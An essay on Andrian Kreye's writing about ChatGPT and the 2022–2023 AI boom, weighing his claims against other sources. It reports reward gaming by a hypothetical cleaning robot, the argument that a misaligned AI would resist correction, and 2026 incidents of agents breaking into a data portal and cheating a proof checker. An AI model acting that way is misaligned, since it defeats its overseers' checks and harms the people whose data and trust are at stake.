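# Andrian Kreye on ChatGPT and the generative AI boom of 2022–2023

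## Who Andrian Kreye is and what he wrote about ChatGPT

Andrian Kreye is a German journalist and author who has followed digital technology since 1989. He is editor-at-large of the Munich daily Süddeutsche Zeitung and was for some years joint head of its Feuilleton, the section for culture, ideas and debate. On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Its success set off a boom in generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. *Der Geist aus der Maschine* (Kreye, 2024) treats that boom as the latest stage in the rise of a digital society over three and a half decades. The title is hard to translate because *Geist* can mean a ghost, a mind or the genie that has left the bottle.

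### From *Tempo* to the Feuilleton

Kreye was not enthusiastic about computers at first. In the spring of 1989 he was 26 and had lived in New York for a year as correspondent of *Tempo*, a German monthly that took pop and fashion as seriously as politics. He had just published his first reports from places in crisis, on street gangs in Los Angeles and the drug war in Colombia. He remembers thinking of computers as office machines for the sort of people who care more about a stereo's wattage than about music. His editors had bought him a portable Mitsubishi that weighed almost six kilos. He left the instructions for connecting the modem in a kitchen cupboard, and printed out what he wrote and faxed the pages to Germany.

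That spring he visited the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, believed that telephones, newspapers, books, film and television would merge into one medium centred on the computer, and he had put computer scientists to work with designers, sociologists and artists to bring this about. The researchers were developing touchscreens, wearable computers and a newspaper that would sort the news by each reader's interests. Kreye also met Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, whose name he did not recognise. AI was in one of its "winters", periods when the field loses funding and researchers. Minsky told him that a computer's power would matter less in future than the number of other computers it could reach. Kreye admits that he did not understand this at the time and only later recognised it as a forecast of the internet.

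In 1991 he heard a wilder version of the same hopes at a rave in San Francisco, where people in neon colours told him about a world community that would form over the internet and pool its knowledge. The next day, one of them showed him The Well, an early online network that Stewart Brand, a veteran of the hippie movement, had set up with the physician Larry Brilliant. Kreye concluded from both visits that digital culture was a movement that used machines to change society. He still writes about AI as cultural history and says little about the engineering.

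He then reported for the Süddeutsche from New York and from crisis regions in Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East, according to the speaker's biography for his talk *Macht Euch die Maschinen untertan* (2018). He later moved back to Munich, his home town. From 2015 to 2020 he ran the Feuilleton with Sonja Zekri, a former Moscow and Cairo correspondent of the paper. *Andrian Kreye*, his profile page for the Munich technology conference DLD, gives his current title as editor-at-large and lists the conversations he has led there, with guests including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

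In the preface to the 2024 book, Kreye describes himself as a reporter and a witness of his time, and says he does not offer a historian's analysis. One drawback of his position is that he knows many of the people he writes about socially. For years he kept running into Minsky at dinners and receptions. He also wrote for Edge.org, the debating forum of the literary agent John Brockman. According to Edge's *The Overdue Debate*, Brockman's dinner guests included the founders of Google and Jeff Bezos of Amazon when they were still young entrepreneurs. Even so, Kreye is not gentle with everyone. In his summary of the chapter on Facebook's leaked internal papers, he calls the network an infernal machine over which Mark Zuckerberg has long since lost control.

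### What he thought before the boom

When Edge.org asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, Kreye answered with *A John Henry Moment* (2015). The essay is the best evidence of his views before ChatGPT, because he could not have fitted it to later events. He called the popular debates about thinking machines "high masses of a new mythology" and found two dogmas in them. One is the hope for a singularity, when an artificial mind superior to the human one awakes. The other is the fear that machines will dominate mankind and finally destroy it. Kreye thought both distracted from something real. John Henry is a railway worker in a late nineteenth-century American folk tale who drills blast holes by hand, beats a steam-powered hammer in a contest and dies of the effort. Kreye used the comparison to shift the question from salvation and doom to work, and to what happens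 to people when a machine can do their job.

Three years later, in October 2018, he published the book *Macht euch die Maschinen untertan*, subtitled "on dealing with artificial intelligence". On 18 November he gave a talk of the same name at TEDxMünchen, a local offshoot of the TED conferences, in the Münchner Kammerspiele theatre. The title adapts God's command in Genesis to fill the earth and subdue it, replacing the earth with machines. A title is thin evidence for an argument, but this one suggests that people are able to subdue machines, which fits his earlier dismissal of both the hope for a superior machine mind and the dread of one.

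The Feuilleton also ran a long series of essays on AI while Kreye was one of its two heads. The essays came from "Possible Minds", a project in which Brockman brought scientists and humanities scholars together to consider what AI might become, and the paper added replies from Europe. Anca Dragan, who teaches computer science at Berkeley, wrote the seventh part, *Der unberechenbare Mensch*, which appeared on 24 April 2019. She explained that her field defines a robot by the states it can be in, the actions it can take and a reward, which is a number it tries to maximize. The robot can behave badly when the reward doesn't match what people want. In an example she borrows from a standard textbook, a cleaning robot that earns reward for every bit of dust it sucks up learns to blow the dust out again so that it can collect it twice. Dragan wanted researchers to include people in the definition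 of the problem from the start, both because people act and react around the robot and because they decide what it should do.

Dragan's essay is good, and a useful reminder of what an educated German reader associated with AI in 2019. Its examples are delivery robots, self-driving cars, diagnostic systems and automated tutors, but not machines that write poems and term papers. The series was called "Der Geist *in* der Maschine" ("The Ghost in the Machine"). The title of Kreye's 2024 book changes "in" to "out of", which matches his preface, where he writes that the days are over when AI sat safely behind the glass of monitors and touchscreens. Stefan Dimitrov, who illustrated Dragan's page, also supplied the picture on the book's cover.

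### ChatGPT and how it works

ChatGPT is based on a large language model, a program that predicts text. Software first cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁). During training, the software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token slightly more probable next time. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because each pick is partly random, the same request can produce a different answer every time. The psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer tested this in February 2023 and described the result in *ChatGPT* (Spitzer, 2023). He asked for a rose in 200 words,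 in the style of Goethe but somewhat wittier, then requested a new answer and got a second text that shared little with the first beyond thorns, scent and garden royalty. He compares the parameters to the strengths of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and puts their number at 175 billion in GPT-3, ChatGPT's forerunner. Kreye writes in his first chapter that modern networks consist of 100 billion artificial neurons, which confuses the cells with the connections between them.

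A model trained this way continues a text, which is not the same as answering a question. OpenAI therefore hired trainers to write conversations in which they played both the user and the chatbot, and to compare and rate the model's replies. The company then used this material to adjust the model further. For the release, OpenAI put a simple chat window on GPT-3.5, a model already out of date inside the company, in the hope that a few laypeople would try it and leave useful data behind. Staff called it a "low-key research preview" and expected little from it. Shortly before the launch, they shortened the name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to ChatGPT. It had a million users after five days and about 100 million in January 2023, according to Spitzer, who reports that TikTok took nine months to reach that number and Instagram about two and a half years. Kreye writes that a few programmers decided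 to let loose on humanity a program that was not ready for it, which makes the launch sound more momentous than it looked to the people who carried it out.

### What Kreye wrote about it

This account of Kreye's views draws on the preface and first chapter of *Der Geist aus der Maschine*, and uses the 2015 essay to check what he thought earlier. It does not draw on his newspaper articles from 2022 and 2023. He wrote the book after the first wave of excitement. By the time he was working on the preface, pollsters had measured how many Germans and Americans were afraid of AI, and American officials and European lawmakers had begun trying to rein in the technology companies. So the book shows what he made of ChatGPT in retrospect but is poor evidence of how he reacted in December 2022. Kreye acknowledges this hindsight at the start of his first chapter, where he remarks that one recognises the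 future best once it is past. He also concedes that even people who had long followed the digital world were surprised by the start of the boom and impressed by its speed.

The subtitle describes the book as "a super-fast history of mankind" for the digital universe, and the structure of its 24 chapters follows from that idea. Most of the early chapters are named after periods of human history, with the Media Lab under hunters and gatherers, San Francisco in 1991 under antiquity, and Amazon under the industrial revolution. Kreye thinks the parallels go beyond the titles. He notes that the internet's undersea cables follow the sea trade routes of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and he likens Silicon Valley to the East India Company, which around 1800 had more soldiers than the British crown.

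Kreye takes his method a little too far when he writes that the digital industry's centre is richer than the nation it operates from. He supports this by comparing the five largest technology companies' 2021 revenue of 1.4 trillion dollars with the American armed forces' 2022 budget of 766 billion. But a military budget doesn't measure a nation's wealth, and the federal government alone collected about four trillion dollars in 2021.

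The book takes up AI well before it gets to ChatGPT. The ninth chapter describes how Germany, in Kreye's telling, invented the new AI and then threw away its place as the digital world's number two. The eleventh, titled "Automation", goes back some twenty years before the boom, to a debate that had already split into enthusiasts and prophets of doom and had taken on religious features that it never lost. The chapter repeats the argument of the 2015 essay and adds a history. The linguist Emily Bender would like people to say "automation" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Kreye prints her suggestion at the front of the book, alongside quotations from Stewart Brand and David Bowie. Chapter 21 describes AI's move from research niches to the world stage, with the champion of the board game Go as the first person to encounter it as a being.

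The last three chapters cover the boom in 48 pages, about a seventh of the main text, and the table of contents describes each chapter in one sentence. Chapter 22, "The iPhone Moment", is about how AI moved from the machine into everyday life and began the next phase in the digitisation of society. In chapter 23, "Superintelligence", AI becomes the world's new operating system "although it produced a lot of nonsense". The preface combines grand terms with deflating remarks in much the same way. Chapter 24, "Supernova", covers machines that recognise feelings, the beginning of a struggle for control of AI, and Europe, which declares itself the centre of a digital humanism.

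At a DLD meeting on AI in 2023, Kreye also interviewed Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for open software, about who controls AI and how the systems could become more trustworthy. In January 2025 he appeared on stage with Fred Jordan, whose company FinalSpark uses living nerve cells as processors. The preface mentions preparations for a trip to a laboratory on Lake Geneva that works on the same idea. In September 2025 he wrote again in his own newspaper about the people whose writing had been used to train the models. According to a summary on the *ChatGPT* page of Perlentaucher, an online magazine that reviews the German press every day, the article reported that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, would soon pay 3,000 euros each to 500,000 authors whose books it had illegally used as training data.

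## What the models could do, and the hype and fear around them

Kreye writes in his preface that the new thing about ChatGPT and its rivals was that people could talk to them as they talk to one another. He adds that AI has begun to push into every corner of life, even into people's heads, and that above all it can now act on its own. He balances these claims with a reference to a "lot of nonsense" in his table of contents.

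The point about talking holds up. The technology journalist Gregor Schmalzried (2025), in *Wir, aber besser*, describes trying GPT-3 in the winter of 2021–22, when it could only continue a text the user had begun. It often got stuck in endless repetition, and complicated requests could produce gibberish. Then he gave it the first three paragraphs of an old story of his, set in a village called Blaurach. In the model's continuation, the village had a surprising number of unexploded bombs, although nobody there had ever seen a battle. Schmalzried had not mentioned bombs, and he liked this plot better than his own. So a program that could sometimes write well already existed before ChatGPT, but hardly anyone outside the field cared. What changed in November 2022 was that people could ask a question and get an answer. Customer-service chatbots had imitated conversation for years, as Rahel Lang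 (2023) points out in *Die Angst vor dem stochastischen Papagei*, but ChatGPT could respond to any request.

The answers were often bad. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," OpenAI's Liam Fedus recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). According to Schmalzried, the launch version could not read images or tables or search the internet, and it treated 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Two years later, ChatGPT could pass the theory part of the German driving test, including the picture questions.

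At the front of his book, Kreye quotes Stewart Brand, who wrote in 1972 that the basic fact of computing remains "garbage in, garbage out". In a report for the German parliament, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, Steffen Albrecht (2023) likewise wrote that the output can only be as good as the input, and that a slant in the training data can reappear in the answers. Bad input accounts for some of the nonsense the models produce, but not for references to articles that nobody wrote. The publisher Barbara Budrich and the computer science student Jannik Esser explain these references in *ChatGPT auf dem Weg zur Weltherrschaft?* (2023). When a user asks for a source, ChatGPT works out which author, title and journal are most probable. The resulting reference can look perfect even though the article doesn't exist, and this can happen even if every reference in the training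 data was genuine.

The claim that AI acts on its own did not fit the ChatGPT of 2022, which only wrote text in response to users' messages. Kreye was writing a year or more later, when companies had begun to connect models to other software. He exaggerates when he adds that the new models, which act independently and help people produce texts, images and videos, have existed for over ten years. Albrecht notes that the transformer, the type of network ChatGPT runs on, has only been in use since 2017.

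### The unfinished release

According to Kreye, others had also built such programs, but only OpenAI did not care that they were not mature enough for mass use.

OpenAI admitted that the program was unfinished. Chief executive Sam Altman called it an early demo with "still a lot of limitations" in his launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog. The company warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" in its launch post, quoted in Neuron Makers' *The Research Preview*.

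It is harder to tell whether OpenAI cared. According to Schmalzried, its leaders were focused on GPT-4 when they met in mid-November 2022. They had repeatedly postponed the release of this much stronger model, and they did not know how the public would react to it or whether anyone would be interested. Putting the older model in a chat window was an easy way to collect some information. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, expected a Twitter thread with 5,000 likes at most. He later told Forbes that nobody at the company had found the chatbot really useful, as Willison also recalls. OpenAI's leaders do not sound as if they were knowingly taking a large risk with the public.

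Some evidence supports Kreye, though. Some employees were nervous that the company was rushing out an unfinished product, and Altman went ahead partly because he hoped to beat a competitor, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. The launch was also so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). The same report describes a staff betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT had a million after five days. The company underestimated its audience by a factor of ten, so it had not prepared for what an audience of that size might do. "Careless" seems about right, which is only slightly milder than Kreye's version.

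Kreye is wrong that OpenAI was alone. On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on some 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts. Meta presented it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopedia articles. Scientists soon showed that it produced fluent but false text, and Meta took the demo down after three days, whereas OpenAI left ChatGPT online. Meta was arguably the more reckless of the two, since OpenAI promised less and Meta offered its model for work in which a made-up finding is about the worst possible failure.

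### A name that sounded like creation

In his first chapter, Kreye traces the excitement about AI back to a 1955 grant application, in which the computer scientist John McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a conference at Dartmouth College. As Kreye tells it, the subject was to be Marvin Minsky's "stochastic neural analog reinforcement calculation", which no committee would have understood. McCarthy wrote "artificial intelligence" instead, a name that suggested science fiction, making the impossible feasible, and creation. Kreye calls this name the first cloud of fairy dust, which distracted people from the fact that they were subordinating themselves to rigid procedures of sorting and calculating.

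The clumsy phrase belonged to SNARC, a machine Minsky built in 1951 from vacuum tubes, electric motors and parts of a bomber's autopilot. It had forty artificial nerve cells and learned to move through a virtual maze like a rat looking for food. Minsky fed it signals, it received a reward for each correct response, and the cells stored what had worked. According to Kreye, SNARC gave people the impression that it behaved, whereas earlier machines had merely functioned. He thinks AI makes the same impression today. The real explanation lies in computer science and requires more abstract thinking than most people can manage, so the name took its place. Kreye therefore considers the name more than a sales pitch and dates the "mystification" of the technology from it.

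This history is too neat. McCarthy wrote the proposal with Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, and neural networks were one of its seven topics, alongside language, abstraction and creativity. "Artificial intelligence" was therefore the name of a much wider programme, not a prettier label for SNARC. The programme started from the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. McCarthy later said that he had also wanted to keep his distance from cybernetics, the rival field around the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The name still misleads the public, but this background makes the fairy dust look less deliberate. Kreye also adds a little mystique of his own when he writes that these were the first machines to follow the rules of computer science instead of the laws of physics, since SNARC's tubes and motors obeyed physics too.

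In the epigraph, Emily Bender recommends saying "automation" instead of "AI" because the plainer word leads to plainer questions, such as what work a company is automating, how well the system does it and who benefits. Lang made a related point in 2023, when she attributed the fear of an overpowering AI largely to the urge to project human traits onto computer programs.

But Kreye does not adopt this remedy himself. A few pages into the first chapter, he writes that automation gave machines their first independence, and that machines making decisions themselves was something new. If he is right about that, "automation" is too weak a word. He complains that the name sounded like creation, but later calls AI a *Schöpferin*, a creator, of texts, images and code. He also writes of a "new life form" in the glass silicon hearts of the machines that people still find alien. This last phrase can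 be read more kindly, because the German *Lebensform* can also mean a way of life, and Kreye adds that people have long since gone along with it, which is an odd thing to say about a creature. Still, he places it inside the machines, and another of his epigraphs is David Bowie's remark that the internet is an alien life form.

Schmalzried opens his book with the same remark and compares the hours he spent with GPT-3 to contact with an extraterrestrial. One of his chapters is called "The Probability Machine", so he knows how the model works. The name "GPT-3" doesn't suggest a mind or a creation either. The impression of talking to someone seems to come mainly from the conversation itself, and a better name for the field would probably not have prevented it.

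### Schneider's attack on the admirers

By the spring of 2023, according to Albrecht, ChatGPT had been used to write columns, at least three papers in scientific journals, speeches in the European Parliament and several German state parliaments, a Christmas sermon and an episode of *South Park*. He worried that so much attention would raise expectations and hinder a realistic assessment. The political monthly Blätter (2023) observed that the Feuilleton, among others, was making ever grander historical comparisons.

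Manfred Schneider, an emeritus professor of German literature in Bochum, published *Die zermalmende Macht des KI-Konformismus* in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung on 1 April. Schneider (2023) attacked the "childlike admiration" for ChatGPT among experts and above all among journalists. He thought the picture of an "intelligence" had drugged them, so that they debated whether chatbots were as clever as people or perhaps conscious, and failed to see that the technology would soon do away with journalism. Chatbots rewrite what already exists and produce what readers expect, he argued, and journalists had been doing the same for years, so they were admiring texts they might have written themselves.

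Schneider argues that the models select what is probable, so a society that lets them write its texts imposes the probable on itself, with a force he calls crushing. His argument does not depend on what the models can do. On this view, better models make things worse because more people will use them. To anyone who takes comfort in the machine's stupidity, he replies that the atomic bomb is intellectually stupid too. He looks for rescue to the 1920s, when artists and scientists, shocked by the mass enthusiasm for the First World War, broke with common sense in Dada, the Bauhaus, Joyce's novels and quantum mechanics.

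Schneider's argument applies to Kreye only in part. Schneider names no journalists, and Kreye's complaint about mystification is close to his own. The argument does count against the idea that nonsense is the technology's main defect, since a chatbot that made no mistakes would satisfy Kreye and alarm Schneider even more. It is weakest where it moves from probability to conformism. A model computes what is likely given everything that came before, so an unusual beginning can lead to an unusual continuation, as with the bombs of Blaurach. In September 2026, Hochwarth (2026) reported in *10.000 KI-Agenten lösen Navier-Stokes-Rätsel* that 10,000 AI agents had found a possible singularity in the equations for fluid flow. If the proof holds, nobody could have got it by rewriting what was already in the archive. Schneider may still be right about the everyday prose that most people ask for.

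### Justified fears and monsters

In the preface, Kreye reports that almost half of all Germans and more than half of Americans are afraid of AI, and that the American share was a third three years earlier. The American numbers roughly match those of the Pew Research Center, which asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, not whether they were afraid. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, 52 per cent in August 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. Someone can easily be more concerned than excited without being afraid. The preface does not give the wording of the question behind the German figure, so "almost half" might cover anything from dread to unease. Kreye cites Pew and the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) for what people worry about.

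People worry about losing control, losing their jobs, growing injustice, false news, digital attacks and autonomous weapons. Kreye considers these worries justified because digital technology has been making all these problems worse for some time. He also treats them as symptoms of "future shock", a term from the 1970s for the distress people feel when things change faster than they can adapt. Slower change would help people adapt, but if their fears about jobs are justified, they would still have reason to worry.

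Kreye has much less sympathy for the AI pioneers who warn of the end of humanity. He writes that they talk as if AI were "a monster, a meteorite or a weapon of mass destruction" and not a technology, but weapons of mass destruction are a technology. He adds that the end of the world is the least of people's worries about AI, but how much people worry about it doesn't show how likely it is. He also counts loss of control among the concrete and justified fears, although that is exactly what the doomsday scenarios are about.

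Kreye cites the physicist Stephen Hawking in support. He thinks people usually quoted Hawking as if he had foretold humanity's imminent end, when Hawking was really expressing the scientist's principle that nothing is certain until someone has proved it. Kreye quotes a 2017 speech in Lisbon, in which Hawking said that AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation and that "we just don't know". The objection to the word "imminent" is fair, but Hawking had told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He repeated the warning in Lisbon, where he treated the uncertainty as a reason to act and said that AI could be the worst event in our history unless people learn to prepare for the risks.

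Kreye agrees that nobody knows whether AI will harm humanity or help it solve problems such as climate change and disease. Yet a page earlier he says the only certainty is that no one need be afraid. As statements about risk, these are inconsistent, because someone who doesn't know whether AI will do harm can't promise that people are safe. They are easier to reconcile as advice about one's state of mind. The end of the preface supports that reading, as Kreye hopes there that the past 35 years can take away fear and sharpen caution. This advice is sensible enough, but it assumes that AI will resemble earlier digital technologies, and he himself says that machines that make decisions are something new.

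The researchers who warned of extinction in 2023 doubted this assumption. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In May Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

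The signatories' case starts from the fact that companies are trying to build systems that plan and act better than people do. Engineers train such a system instead of writing out its goals, and they have no reliable way to check what it has learned to pursue. Whatever the goal, it usually helps to keep running, gain resources and prevent interference. A sufficiently capable system with a slightly wrong goal could therefore resist correction without malice or consciousness, much as Anca Dragan's cleaning robot blows out dust to collect it again, but on a scale that leaves no chance to try again. Kreye grants one of the premises when he writes that AI's creators would soon understand its abilities only in principle. He could still dispute how likely it is that anyone will build a system this capable before learning to control it, and the signatories had no proof of that either.

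Budrich and Esser took a more down-to-earth view, close to Kreye's. In the examples they chose, from copyright infringement to disinformation and the control of information, they found people using a powerful tool for their own interests and no AI with interests of its own.

### What has happened since

Kreye's remark that AI can act on its own has held up better than his remark about "a lot of nonsense", which no longer describes what the best models do. In 2023 Albrecht found that ChatGPT's information was often false, and hard to check because it was so well written and came without evidence. He advised people to use such systems only where they could judge the results themselves or where accuracy mattered less. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has since measured the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans.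 In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. The tasks are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure applies to those with checkable answers, so Albrecht's advice still makes sense for readers who can't check the results.

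The evidence on danger supports Kreye less well. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In one, an agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. Stockhausen's *100 KI-Agenten von Google* (2026) reports that one of a hundred Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs found a gap in the checking system. Within 27 minutes the agents had cheated their way through every open task, and others that exposed the fraud could not stop it. Neither case was a catastrophe, but neither fits the view that the danger lies only in people misusing a tool. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic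 was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of its safeguards or training. That supports Kreye's calm for now, but the support weakens as the models improve.

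## Whether the boom was a turning point, and what it did to journalism and the arts

Kreye thinks the boom was a turning point that had been coming for decades. He writes in his preface that humanity is entering a new phase of digitisation, in which machines are taking over mental work, people communicate with them more and more often, and even emotions are turning into data that a computer can process. He thinks the speed of these changes is wearing down institutions in business, politics and education. But he also writes that humanity is not unprepared, because AI is a technology from the 1950s, the digital society took decades to develop, and even the new kinds of model have existed for over ten years.

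The two halves are compatible, because researchers can know a technology for years before the public takes it up. Kreye's chapter title "The iPhone Moment" fits both. Smartphones already existed in 2007, when Apple made one that people with no interest in gadgets wanted to own. The phrase was already in use when Kreye chose it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced the iPhone moment of AI in March 2023. Meckel and Steinacker also use the phrase in *Alles überall auf einmal*, and they too write of a threshold, in their case one in cultural evolution.

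To suggest what might come next, Kreye recalls a pair of joke photographs from social media. The first shows a desk in 1984, crowded with a fax machine, a globe, a Rolodex, scissors and glue. In the second, from 2014, only a laptop is left. He imagines a third picture with an empty desk and a smartphone, and adds that if AI's developers get their way, the phone will disappear too.

### How old the new AI is

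The computer scientists Friedemann Mattern and Dorothea Wagner (2026) report in *Wie radikal sind die Wirkungen der neuen KI* that German newspapers hardly used the phrase "new AI" before 2022, when its frequency rose sharply. In Google Books, which covers specialist books and journals but no newspapers, the rise begins in 2017. They conclude that something important happened in the field around 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and that the public noticed five years later.

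The boom's roots go back further than the 1950s, where Kreye places them. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described artificial neural networks in 1943, twelve years before AI had a name. Researchers kept improving the learning methods even while funders and the press had lost interest. Eventually a network could learn to read handwritten postcodes from examples alone, whereas programmers had previously had to write special rules for the task. The very large datasets and parallel processors that such training needs became available after 2000.

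So Kreye is right about how old AI is, but the new models are more recent than he claims. For a book published in 2024, "over ten years" means before 2014. Networks could recognise objects in photographs by then, but researchers were only just getting them to produce small, blurry pictures of digits and faces. Nobody had a program that wrote a usable article on request. The error matters because Kreye uses it to reassure people. The newspaper statistics suggest that most Germans had about two years to get used to the new AI before his book came out. He also points out that they had three decades of practice with the internet, which is the better argument.

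He also overstates the break when he writes that people can now, for the first time in history, hand over mental abilities to machines as they once handed over physical work. Mattern and Wagner cite the earlier example of Leibniz, who worked on a mechanical calculator for some four decades. In 1688, preparing for an audience with the emperor in Vienna, he wrote that it showed a machine could do something people had considered peculiar to humans. Once calculators became common, people stopped regarding arithmetic as a sign of intelligence, and the same later happened with chess. Computer scientists call this the "AI effect". On this view, the boom extended an old process to writing and drawing. It is still a big step, because far more people earn their living with words and pictures than ever did with arithmetic.

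Mattern and Wagner also warn against announcing turning points early. In the 1980s Japan started a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers, which alarmed other industrial countries. In 1984 the Neue Zürcher Zeitung worried about lost jobs and declining human abilities, much as newspapers did in 2023. The programme failed, and a long AI winter followed.

### Fire, printing and electricity

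Kreye's largest claim is that the digital age is the fourth big bang of the human mind, after fire, printing and electricity. He says fire added fish and meat to the human diet, and their protein and vitamin B12 made the brain grow. Printing spread people's ideas and knowledge across the planet. Electricity freed them from limits of space and above all of time, and many used that freedom to work with their heads instead of their muscles. He thinks the logical next step was to relieve the brain of its menial work as well. The claim about fire is shaky, because human ancestors ate meat long before they controlled fire. The usual argument for the importance of cooking is that it makes more of the energy in food available.

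It is also very early to rank the digital age alongside printing. Kreye surveys 35 years, and a survey of printing 35 years after Gutenberg's Bible, around 1490, would have missed the Reformation. Kreye knows that enthusiasts were already comparing the internet with fire and printing in the 1990s, when most people doubted them. He quotes the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who in 1995 dismissed online shopping, telework and virtual communities as nonsense. Stoll was badly wrong, but that doesn't prove that the internet is comparable to fire or printing.

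In *Narrative der Weltbeglückung*, an essay in the June 2023 issue of Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, the German media scholar Roberto Simanowski made fun of the Feuilleton for applying the same three comparisons to ChatGPT. He cannot have meant Kreye's book, which came out a year later and applies them to the digital age as a whole, of which ChatGPT is only the latest part.

Simanowski was mainly annoyed by how people used such comparisons. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered the open letter calling for a pause with a parody in which the Catholic Church imposes a six-month moratorium on the printing press in 1440. The comparison made anyone with doubts about a product an enemy of progress. Simanowski reminded his readers that people had celebrated Facebook in 2011 as a tool of democracy, and that six years later The Economist put it on its cover as a threat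 to democracy. Kreye does not make this mistake. He describes the same disappointment in several chapters on hatred, surveillance and Facebook's part in a genocide.

Another of Simanowski's objections does apply to Kreye. The views in a printed book are its author's and differ from one book to the next, but a language model adds its own slant wherever people use it. In Simanowski's example, GPT-3 was asked to summarise an Australian bill for stricter gun laws. Because it had been trained mostly on American texts, its summary warned against losing the right to self-defence, the opposite of what the bill was about. Companies have since worked hard to steer their models' output, so the slant may now come less from the majority of the training texts and more from the company. Either way, one supplier influences millions of texts at once, and printing is a poor guide to this kind of influence.

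Kreye addresses this kind of power more directly when he compares the digital industry to the East India Company. He reports that at its height, around 1800, the company commanded 200,000 men and controlled trade well beyond India, and that the crown then stepped in, mainly with laws. He thinks the digital industry has reached a similar point. But Parliament passed its first major law on the company in 1773, when the company was nearly bankrupt and needed a loan. Its army kept growing for decades afterwards, and the crown took over the government of India only in 1858, after a rebellion. If regulation of the digital industry followed this precedent, the first laws would come early but change little, and governments would gain real control only after a disaster.

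### How fast work changes

In his 2015 essay, Kreye wanted people to talk less about salvation and doom and more about what happens when a machine can do their job. The rush to ChatGPT after its release supports the claim in his chapter summary that AI jumped into everyday life. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because people can try a chatbot out of curiosity and go on working as before. METR's tests of what models can do do not settle the question either, since a company may buy capable software long before it reorganises its work around it.

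If Kreye's comparison with electricity holds, work will probably change slowly. The economist Paul David found that electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first power station in New York. Their share reached half only around 1920. Owners had to rebuild their factories before they could benefit from the new motors.

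In August 2025 the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer told Kreye's newspaper that ChatGPT and its rivals would by no means replace all jobs within ten years, according to Perlentaucher's *Stichwort ChatGPT*. Kreye could agree. He writes that machines are automating mental work, but they can take over many of the tasks in a job without abolishing it.

### "Information wants to be free"

Journalism and the arts had already been through one digital upheaval, which Kreye explains by a misunderstanding of a famous slogan of digital culture, "Information wants to be free". People took it to mean that information should cost nothing, he writes, and this deprived whole industries, above all culture, of their livelihood. The slogan comes from a remark Stewart Brand made in 1984 while sitting with John Brockman at the first hackers' conference, on an old army base in Marin County. Brand said that information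 wants to be expensive because it is so valuable, and that the right information in the right place can change a life. It also wants to be free, because the cost of distributing it keeps falling. These two tendencies conflict. Kreye concludes that Brand was describing a dynamic that the internet would set loose a few years later, rather than stating a creed.

Kreye is right about what Brand said, but Brand's words undermine Kreye's explanation. If falling costs create the pressure towards free information, they would have hurt musicians and newspapers even if everybody had quoted Brand correctly. Record companies lost sales because anyone could copy a song for free, and newspapers lost their classified advertisements to websites that ran them for free. Probably few of the people swapping music files in 1999 were acting on a misreading of Stewart Brand. The slogan may have encouraged some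 publishers to give their articles away online, but that effect is much smaller than the one Kreye describes. At the same conference, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that information should be free but people's time should not, and the arts mostly lost payment for people's time.

The internet made articles cheap to copy, but someone still had to pay a writer to produce them. Language models can now generate passable new ones cheaply, after being trained on articles, books and songs whose authors mostly received nothing.

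### Who pays for the training data

Kreye's September 2025 article on Anthropic covered a case in which an AI company did have to pay. Perlentaucher's summary gives the amount as 3,000 euros per author, but it was about 3,000 dollars, or 2,600 euros, per work. The error may be Perlentaucher's rather than Kreye's. Sasipornkarn (2025) reported for the broadcaster DW that the total was at least 1.5 billion dollars, or 1.3 billion euros.

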